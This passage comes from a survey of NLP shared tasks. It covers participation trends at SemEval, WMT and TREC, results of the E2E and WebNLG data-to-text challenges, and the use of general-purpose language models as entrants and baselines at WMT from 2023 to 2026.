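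The third premise is false because Wysocki and colleagues count a team once for every task it enters. Tasks with several languages inflate submission counts further. Teams in the 2026 sentiment task submitted results for about 4.5 languages on average, presumably often with the same program.

A high number of submissions does not show that a task's data are good. The organisers of the 2026 task machine-translated Russian reviews to create their Tatar data, and a native speaker had to correct 45.5% of the items. Tatar still received at least 20 submissions, like every other language in the task.

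When many systems enter a shared task, the best score rises by luck. Suppose 48 systems each solve 90% of brainteasers in the long run. On a test of 120 puzzles, the best system will typically get about 96% right, even though all are equally good. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their rules increased it by letting each team submit three times and keep its best result.

### What a low number of entries shows

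A shared task may attract few entries because researchers have solved the problem, lost interest in it, or lack the methods to tackle it. At SemEval in 2017, a task on turning English commands into computer code attracted one team. In 2019, a task on answering mathematical questions attracted three. Both problems were too hard for the methods that most teams had at the time, but they have since become central to work on language models.

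People interested in a problem may also take part in shared tasks elsewhere. SemEval had only four machine translation tasks in eight years, and none in 2018 or 2019. Wysocki and colleagues attribute this to WMT, which draws more participants in that area.

*AlexandriaX 2026* (2026) describes a new task on Arabic dialects, in which four teams submitted translations from one dialect into another and three wrote papers. On a variant of BLEU with a maximum of 100, the winning system scored 28.4, and copying the input scored 12.8. Systems still have plenty of room to improve, so the small number of entries cannot mean that the problem is solved. This was also the task's first edition, so it had no established group of teams to draw on.

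Comparing registrations with submissions helps to show whether teams stay out of a shared task because they lack interest or because taking part is too expensive or too much work. The teams that registered for ReproGen in 2021 and then dropped out mainly blamed the cost and the work involved. This suggests that organisers could have attracted more entries by paying for evaluators or choosing smaller studies. If those teams had never registered, better publicity or a different task would have been the more obvious remedy.

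Low participation limits what a shared task's results can show, however interesting the problem is. With four systems, a difference between two methods may easily come from a difference in skill between the teams that used them.

### Is participation falling?

Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* that shared tasks in information retrieval may be coming to an end, and that generative models may be "the final nail in the coffin". They say TREC and its successors were created to share the work of building test collections that no single group could afford. Paying online workers to label documents made it much cheaper for a group to build its own collection, and they say participation around the world has "dropped substantially in recent years" as a result. Language models now make labels cheaper still, and researchers at Microsoft Bing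 found GPT-4's relevance judgements as accurate as those of crowd workers.

They present this as speculation and give neither figures nor a source for the fall in participation. It is also unclear whether they mean registrations, teams or submitted runs. The choice matters because these counts can move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of teams in WMT's translation task rose by about a third, while the number of submissions fell from 105 to 96.

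WMT's growth in teams is evidence against a general decline of shared tasks, but we can infer little from it about retrieval, where groups have different reasons for taking part. A retrieval group that can get reliable labels from a model has less need of TREC's assessors. A translation team still gets human judgements of its system beside its rivals' from WMT, which it could not easily produce alone. Automatic judges cannot yet replace human judges for the top-ranked systems, so the mechanism that Alaofi and colleagues describe should be weaker in translation.

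Language models may have increased participation at WMT while reducing it elsewhere. WMT said in 2025 that it hoped for entries from beginners as well as established groups, and eight of that year's submissions used existing language models through prompting, without any training. Language models let a retrieval group build a test collection by itself, but they also let a small translation team enter a competition it could not have entered before. If so, the rise of a third partly reflects how much easier it has become to enter, as the rise in sentiment analysis did at SemEval.

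A fall in participation would do more damage in retrieval than in translation. TREC's assessors judge only a pool of the documents that the participating systems rank highly. With fewer and more similar systems, the pool misses more of the relevant documents. A later system that finds one of the missed documents may get no credit for it, so the collection becomes less useful to researchers who never took part. A translation test set does not depend on its entrants in this way, because the organisers choose the texts before anyone submits.

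## Which approaches won in data-to-text generation

Between 2017 and 2020, as researchers moved from rules to neural networks, three shared tasks compared both kinds of system for turning data into text. The E2E challenge used restaurant records, and two rounds of WebNLG used facts from a knowledge base. At first, the best rule-based systems were more faithful to the data, while neural systems were more fluent. By 2020, a few neural systems matched human writers on both measures.

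### Four ways to describe a restaurant

One E2E test record describes The Cricketers, a restaurant near Ranch that has a low customer rating and is not family-friendly. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) includes several systems' outputs for this record.

A template system fills gaps in ready-made sentences. A team in Darmstadt wrote the templates for its system, TUDA, by hand. One with gaps for the name, type and landmark produced "The Cricketers is a restaurant located near Ranch", and two more covered the rating and whether the restaurant suits children. If every attribute has a template, the system leaves out no facts, but it describes every low-rated restaurant in much the same way. Other teams extracted templates automatically by replacing the names and values in people's descriptions with gaps. This gives far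 more varied wording but also copies any mistakes in the descriptions.

A grammar-based system starts from an abstract description of meaning. FORGe, from Pompeu Fabra University, has a small hand-written structure for each attribute. Its grammar rules merge these structures, choose a sentence pattern, and then inflect the words and put them in order. For this record, FORGe combined two facts in "The Cricketers, which does not welcome kids, has a low customer rating." Adding an attribute takes expert work, but most of the rules can be reused for other subjects and languages.

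FORGe is also a pipeline, the classic design in which each step works on the previous step's result. Programs can learn some of the steps from data. A pipeline from Tilburg University, entered in WebNLG, put the facts in order, applied sentence rules extracted from training texts, filled in the names, and ranked the results with a language model. For The Cricketers, such a system might put the location first, choose a wording for each fact, and then replace the second "The Cricketers" with "it". Developers can trace a fault to one step, but an early mistake affects every later step.

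A sequence-to-sequence system is a single neural network that learns the whole conversion from examples. Its encoder turns the record, written out as a string of attributes and values, into lists of numbers. Its decoder then produces the text one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability. For a record $x$ and a text of $n$ words $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole text is

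$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each additional word multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, which favours short texts. If every word had a probability of 0.8, the seven words "The Cricketers is a restaurant near Ranch" would have a probability of 0.21, and an 18-word description with all five facts would have a probability of 0.02. A network can learn not to stop so early, but only if its training examples consistently mention every fact in the input.

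Many teams used reranking, in which a neural network produced several texts and a second program ranked lower any that left out or added an attribute. Many also used delexicalisation, replacing names and landmarks with placeholders during training and putting the real ones back afterwards, so that the network could handle names it had never encountered.

### The E2E challenge

"E2E" stands for end-to-end, because the organisers, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, were mainly interested in systems that learn to turn records into text without anyone marking which words express which attribute. They wanted to know whether such systems would write richer text if trained on more varied examples. They paid crowd workers two cents per record and collected 51,426 descriptions of 6,039 records.

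For a fifth of the data, workers saw icons on a map instead of words, so they could not copy the record's wording. In a pilot, someone who read that a cheap Japanese restaurant welcomed families called it a "family friendly restaurant", while someone who saw the picture wrote that it "caters for everyone, including families with small children".

The workers who wrote the descriptions lost no pay for skipping an attribute. When the organisers checked 50 descriptions, 11 left out information and 9 added some. A system that imitated its training data perfectly would therefore omit or add information in about 40% of its descriptions.

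The E2E NLG Challenge's test set had 630 records, with more attributes on average than the training records and no combination that had appeared in training. Teams received it two weeks before the deadline (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, 2018). Of the 20 primary systems, 12 were sequence-to-sequence networks, three learned from data in other ways, two used rules and three used templates.

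Crowd workers saw the record when they judged quality but not when they judged naturalness. According to the E2E NLG Challenge website, quality would be the main measure in a real application. The table shows eight of the 21 systems, counting the organisers' baseline. The last column gives the number of different words each system used across the test set, excluding restaurant names.

| System | Method | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Texts with exactly the right facts | Different words |
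|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | Three combined networks, reranking | 1 | 2–3 | 74% | 74 |
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 2–4 | 5–10 | 74% | 57 |
| TGen (baseline) | Network, reranking | 3–6 | 4–8 | 69% | 83 |
| Slug-alt | Slug trained only on complex sentences | 5–7 | 13–17 | 70% | 88 |
| FORGe1 | Grammar | 10–14 | 18–19 | 68% | 88 |
| TR2 | Mined templates | 15–16 | 20–21 | 73% | 399 |
| Adapt | Network aiming at variety, no reranking | 17–19 | 18–19 | 51% | 455 |
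| Sheff2 | Plain network | 20–21 | 1 | 26% | 59 |

The organisers declared Slug, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, the overall winner. Sheff2, a plain neural network from Sheffield, came first on naturalness but shared last place on quality. Its texts were among the shortest and left out the most information. The judges rating naturalness could not see the record, so they could not notice what was missing.

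The baseline, TGen, was a neural network with reranking that Dušek had helped to develop. No primary system beat its average over five automatic metrics, and only Slug was clearly better on quality. Three entries were built on TGen, and none of them clearly improved on its quality. The choice of baseline affects how much progress a campaign seems to show. If the organisers had instead used a plain neural network like Sheff2, 18 of the other 19 entries would have ranked above it on quality.

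The automatic metrics were also a poor guide to the quality of the hand-written systems. TUDA ranked 14th of 21 on the average of the automatic scores but shared second place in the human evaluation. The correlations between these scores and the human judgements were all below 0.2.

### Left out, made up or repeated

Systems both omitted and invented facts, though omissions were more common. For a coffee shop called Cotto, TGen added a low price range that was not in the record, and Sheff2 called the shop a pub.

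The exact rate of such errors is uncertain. Crowd workers marked added information in 19% of TUDA's texts, but a script that searched for known phrasings found all of them correct. Dušek and colleagues did not check the workers' answers, so some of their judgments may be wrong. The script probably overrated TUDA, because the system used a small set of templates, which are easy to match with patterns. The two methods agree better on the worst systems, including Sheff2, whose texts the script found correct only 5% of the time.

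Safe systems produced repetitive text. TUDA used 57 different words, against 542 in a set of human descriptions with one for each record. Adapt and TR2 came much closer to the human vocabulary but ranked low on quality. The best evidence that variety lowered quality comes from Slug and Slug-alt, because the same team built both and changed mainly the training examples. Slug-alt produced 855 different three-word sequences, against Slug's 507, but scored lower on both quality and naturalness. It described The Cricketers as "a family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly", and by the script's count 78% of its texts were correct, against 91% of Slug's.

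Later researchers used the same data to work on both problems. Some gave the network a plan to follow, such as the number of sentences or the position of a contrast, so they could vary the text while still controlling its content. In 2019 Dušek and others removed errors from the data to measure how much harm the errors had done.

### WebNLG 2017 and unfamiliar subjects

E2E tested systems on new combinations of familiar attributes, and WebNLG also tested them on subjects missing from the training data. WebNLG's inputs are sets of triples from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Each triple has a subject, a property and a value. One input has three triples giving the astronaut John Blaha's birthplace, birth date and occupation, "fighter pilot". A system has to turn "occupation" into something like "worked as" and fit the facts into one or more sentences.

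*The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes 25,298 pairs of data and text in 15 categories. Ten categories, such as astronauts and airports, appeared in both the training and test data. The other five, including athletes and politicians, appeared only in the test data. Of the 159 properties in these unseen categories, 108 never occurred in training. Six teams entered eight systems. The table gives BLEU scores, out of 100, for four of these systems and the baseline.

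| System | Method | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT Centre | Network working on pieces of words | 60.6 | 10.5 |
| Melbourne | Network with placeholders and entity types | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Tilburg | Statistical translation | 54.3 | 29.9 |
| Baseline | Network with placeholders | 52.4 | 6.1 |
| FORGe | Grammar | 40.9 | 35.7 |

The ADAPT Centre's network came first on seen categories but seventh of nine on unseen ones, while FORGe came eighth on seen categories and first on unseen ones. The baseline failed on unseen categories even though it used placeholders, probably because it replaced names with the word for their category, such as "astronaut", so a new category brought a new placeholder. Melbourne's network also attached the DBpedia type of each person or thing, which may have helped it apply what it had learned to new categories.

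FORGe's developers wrote a meaning structure by hand for every property in the training and evaluation data, which the rules allowed. They had therefore already worked with the categories that were new to the networks. FORGe's success shows that experts could adapt a grammar quickly, but not that a grammar generalises by itself, and the ranking doesn't account for the time the experts spent.

Gardent and colleagues published only automatic scores in 2017 because the human evaluation was not ready. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) reports that FORGe scored well on every criterion in that evaluation, for both seen and unseen categories. The organisers therefore made it the baseline for the next round.

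### WebNLG 2020 and pretrained models

By 2020, most teams fine-tuned an existing model instead of training a network from scratch. They took T5 or BART, which had already learned from large amounts of general text, and trained it further on WebNLG data. The organisers added a Russian track and a reverse task, turning text into triples. The English training data covered 16 categories, and the test data added three new ones (films, scientists and musical works) as well as new people and things in familiar categories.

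Judges scored each system's texts for 178 English inputs on five criteria, from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores for coverage (whether the text describes all the data) and fluency.

| System | Method | Coverage, seen categories | Coverage, unseen categories | Fluency, seen categories | Fluency, unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI | Learned planner, then T5 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
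| Ohio State | T5 | 94.3 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Facebook | BART | 93.5 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| NILC (São Paulo) | BART | 94.4 | 72.2 | 87.3 | 67.3 |
| UPC (Barcelona) | Network without a pretrained model | 82.2 | 73.2 | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| RALI (Montreal) | 200 hand-written templates | 93.8 | 95.8 | 79.2 | 74.6 |
| FORGe (baseline) | Grammar | 95.3 | 91.2 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Human references | – | 95.5 | 95.2 | 88.1 | 90.5 |

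The rule-based systems still covered the data as well as people did, but they were still less fluent. The best neural systems were fluent and no longer left out facts. The systems from Amazon AI and Ohio State were in the top group with the human references on all five criteria.

Castro Ferreira and colleagues warn against concluding that machines had solved the task. WebNLG has a restricted vocabulary, and its human-written texts tend to express each property in a similar way, which makes them easier to match than ordinary prose. In Russian, two systems were rated significantly more fluent than the references. The organisers attribute this to weaknesses in the Russian data, which they produced by machine-translating the English texts and having people correct the result.

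The organisers also identified 21 careless annotators, who had supplied about a quarter of the English ratings, and replaced most of those ratings. Some system papers may therefore report human scores that differ from the final ones.

Pretrained models quickly made some earlier techniques, such as delexicalisation, less important. Dušek and colleagues had judged delexicalisation the best way to handle unfamiliar names in a limited domain. At WebNLG 2020, Huawei was the only neural entrant that the organisers describe as using it, and its system finished near the bottom. WebNLG ran again in 2023, with languages that have far less training data.

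### What a win proves

Slug combined three networks, a program that checked the facts, and extra training examples made by splitting descriptions into single sentences. This combination, as tuned by its team, beat the other entries on 630 restaurant records. Because a shared task ranks only complete systems, the ranking doesn't show which component was responsible or whether another team would have done as well with the same design.

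van Miltenburg, van der Lee and colleagues, in *Evaluation rules!*, distinguish an architecture, which is an abstract design, from a system that implements it and from the model that results when the system is trained on particular data. They complain that people often treat shared tasks as contests for the best model, when the results should teach researchers about architectures. The complaint is fair, but the rankings invite this reading because organisers can only score the output of trained models. Dušek and colleagues acknowledge that the E2E systems differed in more than one respect at a time.

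The human ranking depended on which run a team chose as its primary, as well as on its method. The E2E website also lists automatic scores for the runs that teams did not name as primary. One of these, from Thomson Reuters, has the highest BLEU score of all, 0.68. The company's primary network scored 0.63 and ranked 17–19 on quality. Nobody rated the other run, so it is unknown whether people would have preferred it.

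Chance also affects the results, because training the same network twice can produce different models. In its 2020 call for participation, WebNLG let teams enter several systems but only one output from each, and asked them not to submit the same non-deterministic system repeatedly. This stops a team from improving its chances by entering many runs of one system, but it also means that readers cannot tell from the results how much of a gap between two systems is due to chance.

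### Better evidence about methods

Evidence for a method is stronger when it helps several independent teams than when it helps a single winner. In E2E, five teams built sequence-to-sequence networks that reranked finished texts by their facts, and five built networks that did not. Every network with reranking ranked above every network without it on quality. If reranking made no difference and the order were random, this would happen about once in 252 times. The networks without reranking also had the five lowest shares of exactly correct texts, as one would expect if the fact check caused the difference in quality.

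Teams that added a check may have ranked higher because they were more careful in general. However, Henry Elder and Sebastian Gehrmann worked on both a system with reranking (Harvard's) and one without (Adapt's), and Harvard's ranked higher. Adapt was also aiming at variety, so reranking may not be the only reason for the difference. Two of the teams without reranking tried to make their networks cover the whole record by adjusting how the decoder attends to the input, but still finished near the bottom. Together, these results are good evidence for checking finished texts, at least with the networks of 2017 and noisy training data.

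The same kind of comparison gives weaker evidence about pretrained models. Castro Ferreira and colleagues concluded that systems based on BART covered the data less well than those based on T5. All six T5 systems scored between 88 and 95 on coverage. Of the four systems in the BART family, two scored about 93 and two about 80. T5 looks like the safer choice, but the two better BART systems beat three of the T5 systems, so BART itself did not prevent good coverage. The BART models also differed between teams. Orange, for example, did its own pretraining on 57 million Wikipedia sentences, while Charles University used a multilingual version.

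An ablation, in which a team removes or changes one part of its own system and measures the difference, can isolate a cause more cleanly than a comparison between teams. Orange found that extra pretraining and extra data helped, while ordering the training examples by size made the results worse. Orange's place near the bottom of the human ranking does not invalidate these findings, because they compare versions of the same system, but the effects may not carry over to a better system.

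The organisers of WebNLG 2020 ran a similar comparison by entering FORGe twice, once with its 2017 grammars and once with improved ones. Both versions used the same meaning structures and dictionaries. The improved grammars raised average fluency from 80.9 to 82.4. The whole gain came from the seen categories, where fluency rose by 7.6 points, while on new entities and new categories it fell by more than a point. Some of this may be noise, since only 54 inputs came from seen categories, but the developers may also have improved the rules for the kinds of sentence they knew.

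Rerunning an old system also makes it easier to compare one campaign with the next. On unseen categories, the 2017 version of FORGe, a grammar-based system, had a BLEU score of 35.7 in 2017 and 34.6 in 2020, while the best neural score rose from 33.3 to 49.2. The gaps between FORGe and the best neural system are not strictly comparable, because the test categories and scoring details changed and the 2020 networks had more training categories. But FORGe's score barely changed, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the neural systems' progress. Pretraining is a better explanation, since eight of the ten English entries that used T5 or BART scored above 40 on the unseen categories in 2020, and none of the other four did.

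The labels "rule-based" and "template-based" can also explain little about how well a system performs. In WebNLG 2017, a system from the University of Information Technology in Ho Chi Minh City, which extracted its rules from training texts, came last on two of the three metrics and tied for last on the third. A few months later, a rule-based system from the same university ranked 3–5 of 21 on quality in E2E. In 2020, its two developers, Trung Tran and Dang Tuan Nguyen, entered a system for Saigon University that used mined templates and reached the top group for coverage.

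None of these comparisons controls for the training data, even though the data affects some methods more than others. Van Miltenburg and colleagues counted the properties in WebNLG's training texts and found that "country" occurs 2,150 times, while 76 of the 246 properties occur fewer than ten times. They expect neural networks to do worse on the rare ones. To test this, they propose using templates to generate several versions of the same corpus that differ only in how often each property appears, then training the same architectures on each version. The texts would be less natural than human ones, but any difference in results between versions could only come from property frequency.

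## General-purpose language models as entrants and baselines

The teams in WebNLG 2020 started from general models such as T5, but most still trained them on the task's own examples. By 2023 a team could skip this training by prompting a large language model, which means giving it written instructions and perhaps a few examples. A team can therefore use one model for every task in a campaign. Organisers can also run the same model as a baseline, and it may rank first.

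### One model, many tasks

The 2023 round of WebNLG covered Russian and four languages with far less text online: Breton, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. Professional translators produced the test texts for these four, but the training texts were machine translations from English. Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz of Dublin City University entered without training a model. They gave GPT-3.5 a few examples, had it describe the input facts in English, and passed the result to Google Translate. Their system beat the other entries by wide margins in all four languages on every automatic metric. Its best scores, for Welsh, were well below those of the lowest-ranked English system of 2020.

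This is good evidence that two people could get usable text in these languages from two commercial services, but weaker evidence about language models, because Google Translate did the hard part of the task, which was writing Irish or Maltese. Belz was also one of the organisers.

EVALITA, a campaign for Italian language technology, offered a broader test in the same year. A group from the universities of Rome Tor Vergata and Turin entered every task with the same two models. They rewrote each task as an instruction and trained the models on the combined data from all the tasks. Their better model, an Italian version of LLaMA, came first in 41% of the 22 subtasks and in the top three in 64%. Specialised systems still won more than half of the subtasks, but each covered only a small part of the campaign. Some subtasks also had few entrants, so first place in those means less.

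WMT organisers have since designed a shared task around such models, the Multilingual Instruction task, which began in 2025 with five kinds of problem in 30 languages: translation, linguistic puzzles, open-ended writing, summarising across languages, and judging other models' answers. Machine Translate lists eight system papers for the 2026 round, and the organisers titled their findings "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots". Although a general model may be able to attempt every task, some teams still specialised to compete. One trained separate add-on weights for summarisation and question answering, and another used a program to route each task to its own procedure.

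### Altered and invented facts

A general-purpose model brings its own knowledge to a data-to-text task. If the record says where an astronaut was born, the model may already know the answer from Wikipedia, and its text may be correct for the wrong reason. The 2024 GEM task tested for this with three versions of its data:

- Factual records came from WebNLG or Wikidata, a public database of facts.
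- Counterfactual records had each name, place or date replaced by another of the same kind.
- Fictional records had made-up names in place of the real ones.

Suppose the factual record gives John Blaha's birthplace as San Antonio and the counterfactual one gives it as Oslo. The text for the counterfactual record should say Oslo, and a system that writes San Antonio has relied on memory. If this happens often, the system will score lower on the counterfactual records than on the factual ones. The fictional records test whether a system can describe an invented person who is absent from its training data.

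A system may score lower on altered records for reasons other than having memorised the originals. Swapping values can produce an implausible record, such as a person who dies before being born, and a system may smooth over the contradiction as a human writer might. Unfamiliar names are also harder to inflect in languages such as Russian. The fictional records help to separate these causes, since they have unfamiliar names but no true version to recall. If a system does well on them and badly on the counterfactual ones, interference from memory or implausible combinations of facts are likelier explanations than unfamiliar names.

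The entries ranged from hand-written rules combined with a small T5 model to prompted language models. One Dublin team fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B on English and translated its output into the other eight languages. In the team's own tests, it came close to GPT-3.5.

### Winners at WMT from 2023 to 2025

Only two systems in WMT's 2023 translation task were based on large language models, one of them GPT-4. They did well in most language pairs, but two systems were weak evidence for a general conclusion. A year later, most of the 28 participants used such models. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the organisers ran themselves, was the best system overall, winning nine of 11 language pairs. The best system from a participating team was Unbabel's Tower 70B, a language model adapted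 for translation, which won eight.

By 2025 most teams were using language models, usually by fine-tuning them. Kocmi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system, winning 14 of the 16 language pairs. As before, no team had entered the best system. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the best constrained system, reached the winning cluster in three pairs when compared with all systems and in ten when compared only with other constrained systems.

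Dranch (2025), a consultant and co-author of the findings paper, writes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that dedicated translation engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task. This suggests that customers should at least test a general model. It is weak evidence on whether translation needs a specialised system, since commercial engines are also built to be fast and cheap, and WMT's ranking doesn't account for speed or price.

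### Results and open models in 2026

WMT (2026) announced that the organisers would collect mainly open-weight models that year, whose parameters anyone can download, and fewer proprietary ones. They would collect a larger pool for benchmarking in a few language pairs. If there were too many entries to judge, they promised to drop the worst unconstrained systems and keep every constrained one.

*In the Blind* recomputed the results for 16 of the 23 language pairs from the released human judgements. Its researchers had entered PseudoRef, a system that picked one translation of each document from the output of seven models. They then compared it with the six strongest participating systems on the same paragraphs. The table averages their comparisons to give each system's lead over PseudoRef, in points out of 100.

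| System | How it was made | Lead over PseudoRef |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed general-purpose model | 6.8 |
| TRIVE | Agent that combines and verifies translations | 6.7 |
| Wayfinder | Several models combined, with checks afterwards | 6.7 |
| Lumen | Model trained to translate under instructions | 6.6 |
| University of Amsterdam | Choice among translations by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.8 |
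| GPT-5.5 | Closed general-purpose model | 4.3 |

These figures are not the official ranking, and the top four systems are too close to separate. Three teams performed about as well as the best general-purpose model, a better result for participants than in most language pairs of the previous two years.

Human translation from scratch ranked first overall, though it was available for only six of the 16 pairs. Post-edited machine translation ranked eighth when every paragraph counted equally and second when every document did. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which ranked the entries with an automatic judge, placed post-edited translation first and translation from scratch in the middle.

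The open models did much worse than the closed ones. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026), a page on a website that compares models, gives average ranks from WMT's human evaluation across language pairs:

| Model | Weights | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 17.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 22 |
| Command A+ | Open | 26 |
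| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 41.5 |

PseudoRef's results support this. On paragraphs where it kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored within about two points of the six strongest systems. On paragraphs where it kept one by an open model, it scored 14 to 17 points below all six. The second group of paragraphs was no harder, since the strong systems scored about the same on both. However, the gap probably overstates the weakness of open models. Those used had at most 32 billion parameters, and PseudoRef chose among candidates with an automatic metric, so it will have kept some bad translations that the metric scored too highly.

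A model that can attempt every language may not be able to write all of them. An early version of PseudoRef's selection program chose text in the wrong language for 54 of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, and 51 of those were in Russian. The program chose from all seven models' attempts, and its metrics did not penalise text in the wrong language.

### Entries made from other companies' models

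The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry trained nothing. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the system works as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 translates a document, then tries seven more times to improve on its latest version. Gemini 3.5 Flash does the same, which gives eight versions from each model.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash, now acting as the judge, compares every pair of versions from the same model. It does so twice, with the order reversed, because such judges tend to favour one position.
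3. A version gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and the highest total wins its group.
4. The judge compares each group winner with the versions from the other model, and the system submits the winner with the higher total.

This takes 142 comparisons per document, whereas comparing all 16 versions with one another in both orders would take 240. Six other entries at WMT 2026, including Wayfinder and TRIVE, have titles that describe agents, ensembles or a choice among models.

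An entry that combines general-purpose models has a team, a system paper and a method that others can copy, but its models are much like those that organisers run as baselines, so the line between entrant and baseline is unclear. It is also hard to tell how much the team added. Amsterdam finished half a point ahead of GPT-5.5 and two points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it used neither model. A comparison with the models it did use, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would be more useful, but LLM Reference gives no WMT score for either. Organisers could fill this gap by asking each team for one plain translation from every model it used and having judges score a sample.

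### Small models trained for one job

Prompting a large model does not always give the best results. SIGTURK, a group for research on Turkic languages, ran a 2026 task on translating English scientific texts into Turkish with the right technical terms. In one subtask, systems used a glossary to correct a draft translation. According to FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat the organisers' best baseline, GPT-5.2. The organisers add that models still followed expert terminology much less well than human experts did.

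In WMT's terminology task, systems translated whole documents from English into Polish and from Spanish into Basque, and were scored on using the terms that a glossary prescribed. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) describes an entry that was an open model with 7 billion parameters. It used the prescribed term 94.2% of the time, against 95.7% for the leading entry and 96.4% for the human reference. Only two of the 22 submissions beat it on both terminology and similarity to the reference.

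Liao and Melero also tested what made their training work. They had their previous model translate each training example without a glossary, and discarded the nearly half where it already used the right terms, because these could not teach a model to follow a glossary. They then trained otherwise identical models on the same amount of terminology data, with different shares of the remaining, hard examples. Accuracy on the 2025 test set rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. The gain was largest for Russian, which was not in the terminology training data, so the models must have learned something about using glossaries in general.

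These results support specialised training where the task has a precise requirement that a general model tends to ignore, but they are weaker evidence about translation as a whole. On the same 2025 test set, Liao and Melero's released model reached 94.0%, while a system apparently built on OpenAI's o3 reached 99.1% and was also closer to the references. Using the prescribed term can also conflict with good writing. The 2026 glossary prescribed one Polish phrase for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a faithful translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" had to use the same phrase twice. On English–Polish, several systems used the prescribed terms more often than the human translator did.

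### What the entrants still share

When organisers prompt a closed model, it has the same task, test inputs and judges as the other systems, but not the same training data, and no system paper describes it.

Nobody outside the company that builds a proprietary model knows what data the model was trained on. New test texts, such as WMT's, protect against memorised answers but do not equalise the training data. If Gemini beats a university's model, the ranking does not show whether the cause was a better method, far more text or better data for that language. WMT's constrained track does not equalise training data either, but its finished models are public.

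The organisers' prompt also affects the result. *In the Blind* compared GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,706 documents, using an automatic metric that predicts errors on a scale from 0 to 25. With WMT's instructions, Gemini had the lower error, 4.47 against 4.74. Adding an instruction to analyse the source text first improved GPT-5.5 to 4.45 and worsened Gemini to 4.56, reversing their order. These differences are small and the metric is unreliable for comparing good translations, but a team entering GPT-5.5 could have chosen the prompt that gave it the lower error.

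A closed model may also change or disappear. The best general-purpose model of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was a preview version, and in November LLM Reference still excluded it from its recommendations for that reason. The site's top pick for translation was Command A+, with an average rank of 26, because its rules also excluded the other models with better scores. Successive versions of one product can behave very differently, so a result for "Gemini Flash" without a version number would be almost meaningless. When Wu and colleagues had models judge pairs of English–Chinese translations in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 51% of pairs and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 14%.

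Finally, no team is responsible for an entry that the organisers run themselves. WMT requires participants to write a system paper and complete a questionnaire about their model, but it could not require either from Google when the organisers ran Gemini. The winners of 2024 and 2025 therefore have scores but no account of their methods. The companies in Category C of the first TREC also kept their methods secret, but they had chosen to enter and prepared their own runs.

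### The case for running them anyway

Leaving these models out would make the comparison worse for most readers. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2025 ranking, a reader could have concluded that the best team entry in each language was the best translation available. Teams and anyone choosing a system need to know that a model they could simply prompt did better in most pairs. The SIGTURK result is interesting only because the organisers ran GPT-5.2. Researchers would have learned much less from a 4-billion-parameter model beating a weak baseline.

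When organisers run a company's model themselves, the test also has safeguards that the company's own tests lack. The organisers choose the texts, the judges don't know which system produced which translation, and the results are published even if the model does badly. WMT planned to collect all the models' translations between the release of the test set and the teams' deadline, so the models would have no more time with the texts than the teams did.

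This reply is convincing about which systems are good at a given moment. It does not answer the complaint about methods, because nobody can learn how to build a better model from a closed model's rank. It also does not help with comparisons over time, for which WMT's shift towards open-weight models is a better remedy. WMT's organisers can rerun Gemma 4 in 2030, as WebNLG's organisers reran FORGe, if they keep its weights and the prompt they used. Its score would show how much harder or easier the test had become. However, open weights do not reveal the training data, and a 2026 campaign that ran only open models would have left out the two general-purpose models that judges ranked highest.

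## Whether shared tasks steer research, and what their written record adds

Scott and Moore expected shared tasks to narrow research on generation, and supporters expected them to revive it. Both sides assumed that shared tasks strongly influence research, but a campaign may only reflect work that researchers would have done anyway. It may instead redirect them to a topic or method they would otherwise have neglected, or narrow the field by drawing them away from everything else. One campaign can do each of these at different times, and each would leave different evidence.

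| Claim | Evidence for it | Another possible cause of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Interest was already rising before the campaign, and rose as fast in areas without one | Researchers prepared for a campaign they knew was coming |
| Redirecting | Newcomers move to the topic when the campaign starts and leave when it ends | Funding started and stopped at the same time |
| Narrowing | Other topics, methods or measures lose ground, more than in similar areas without a campaign | One method became much better or cheaper |

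Nobody can rerun the history of a field without its campaigns, and most studies can only compare dates.

### Campaigns that came with money

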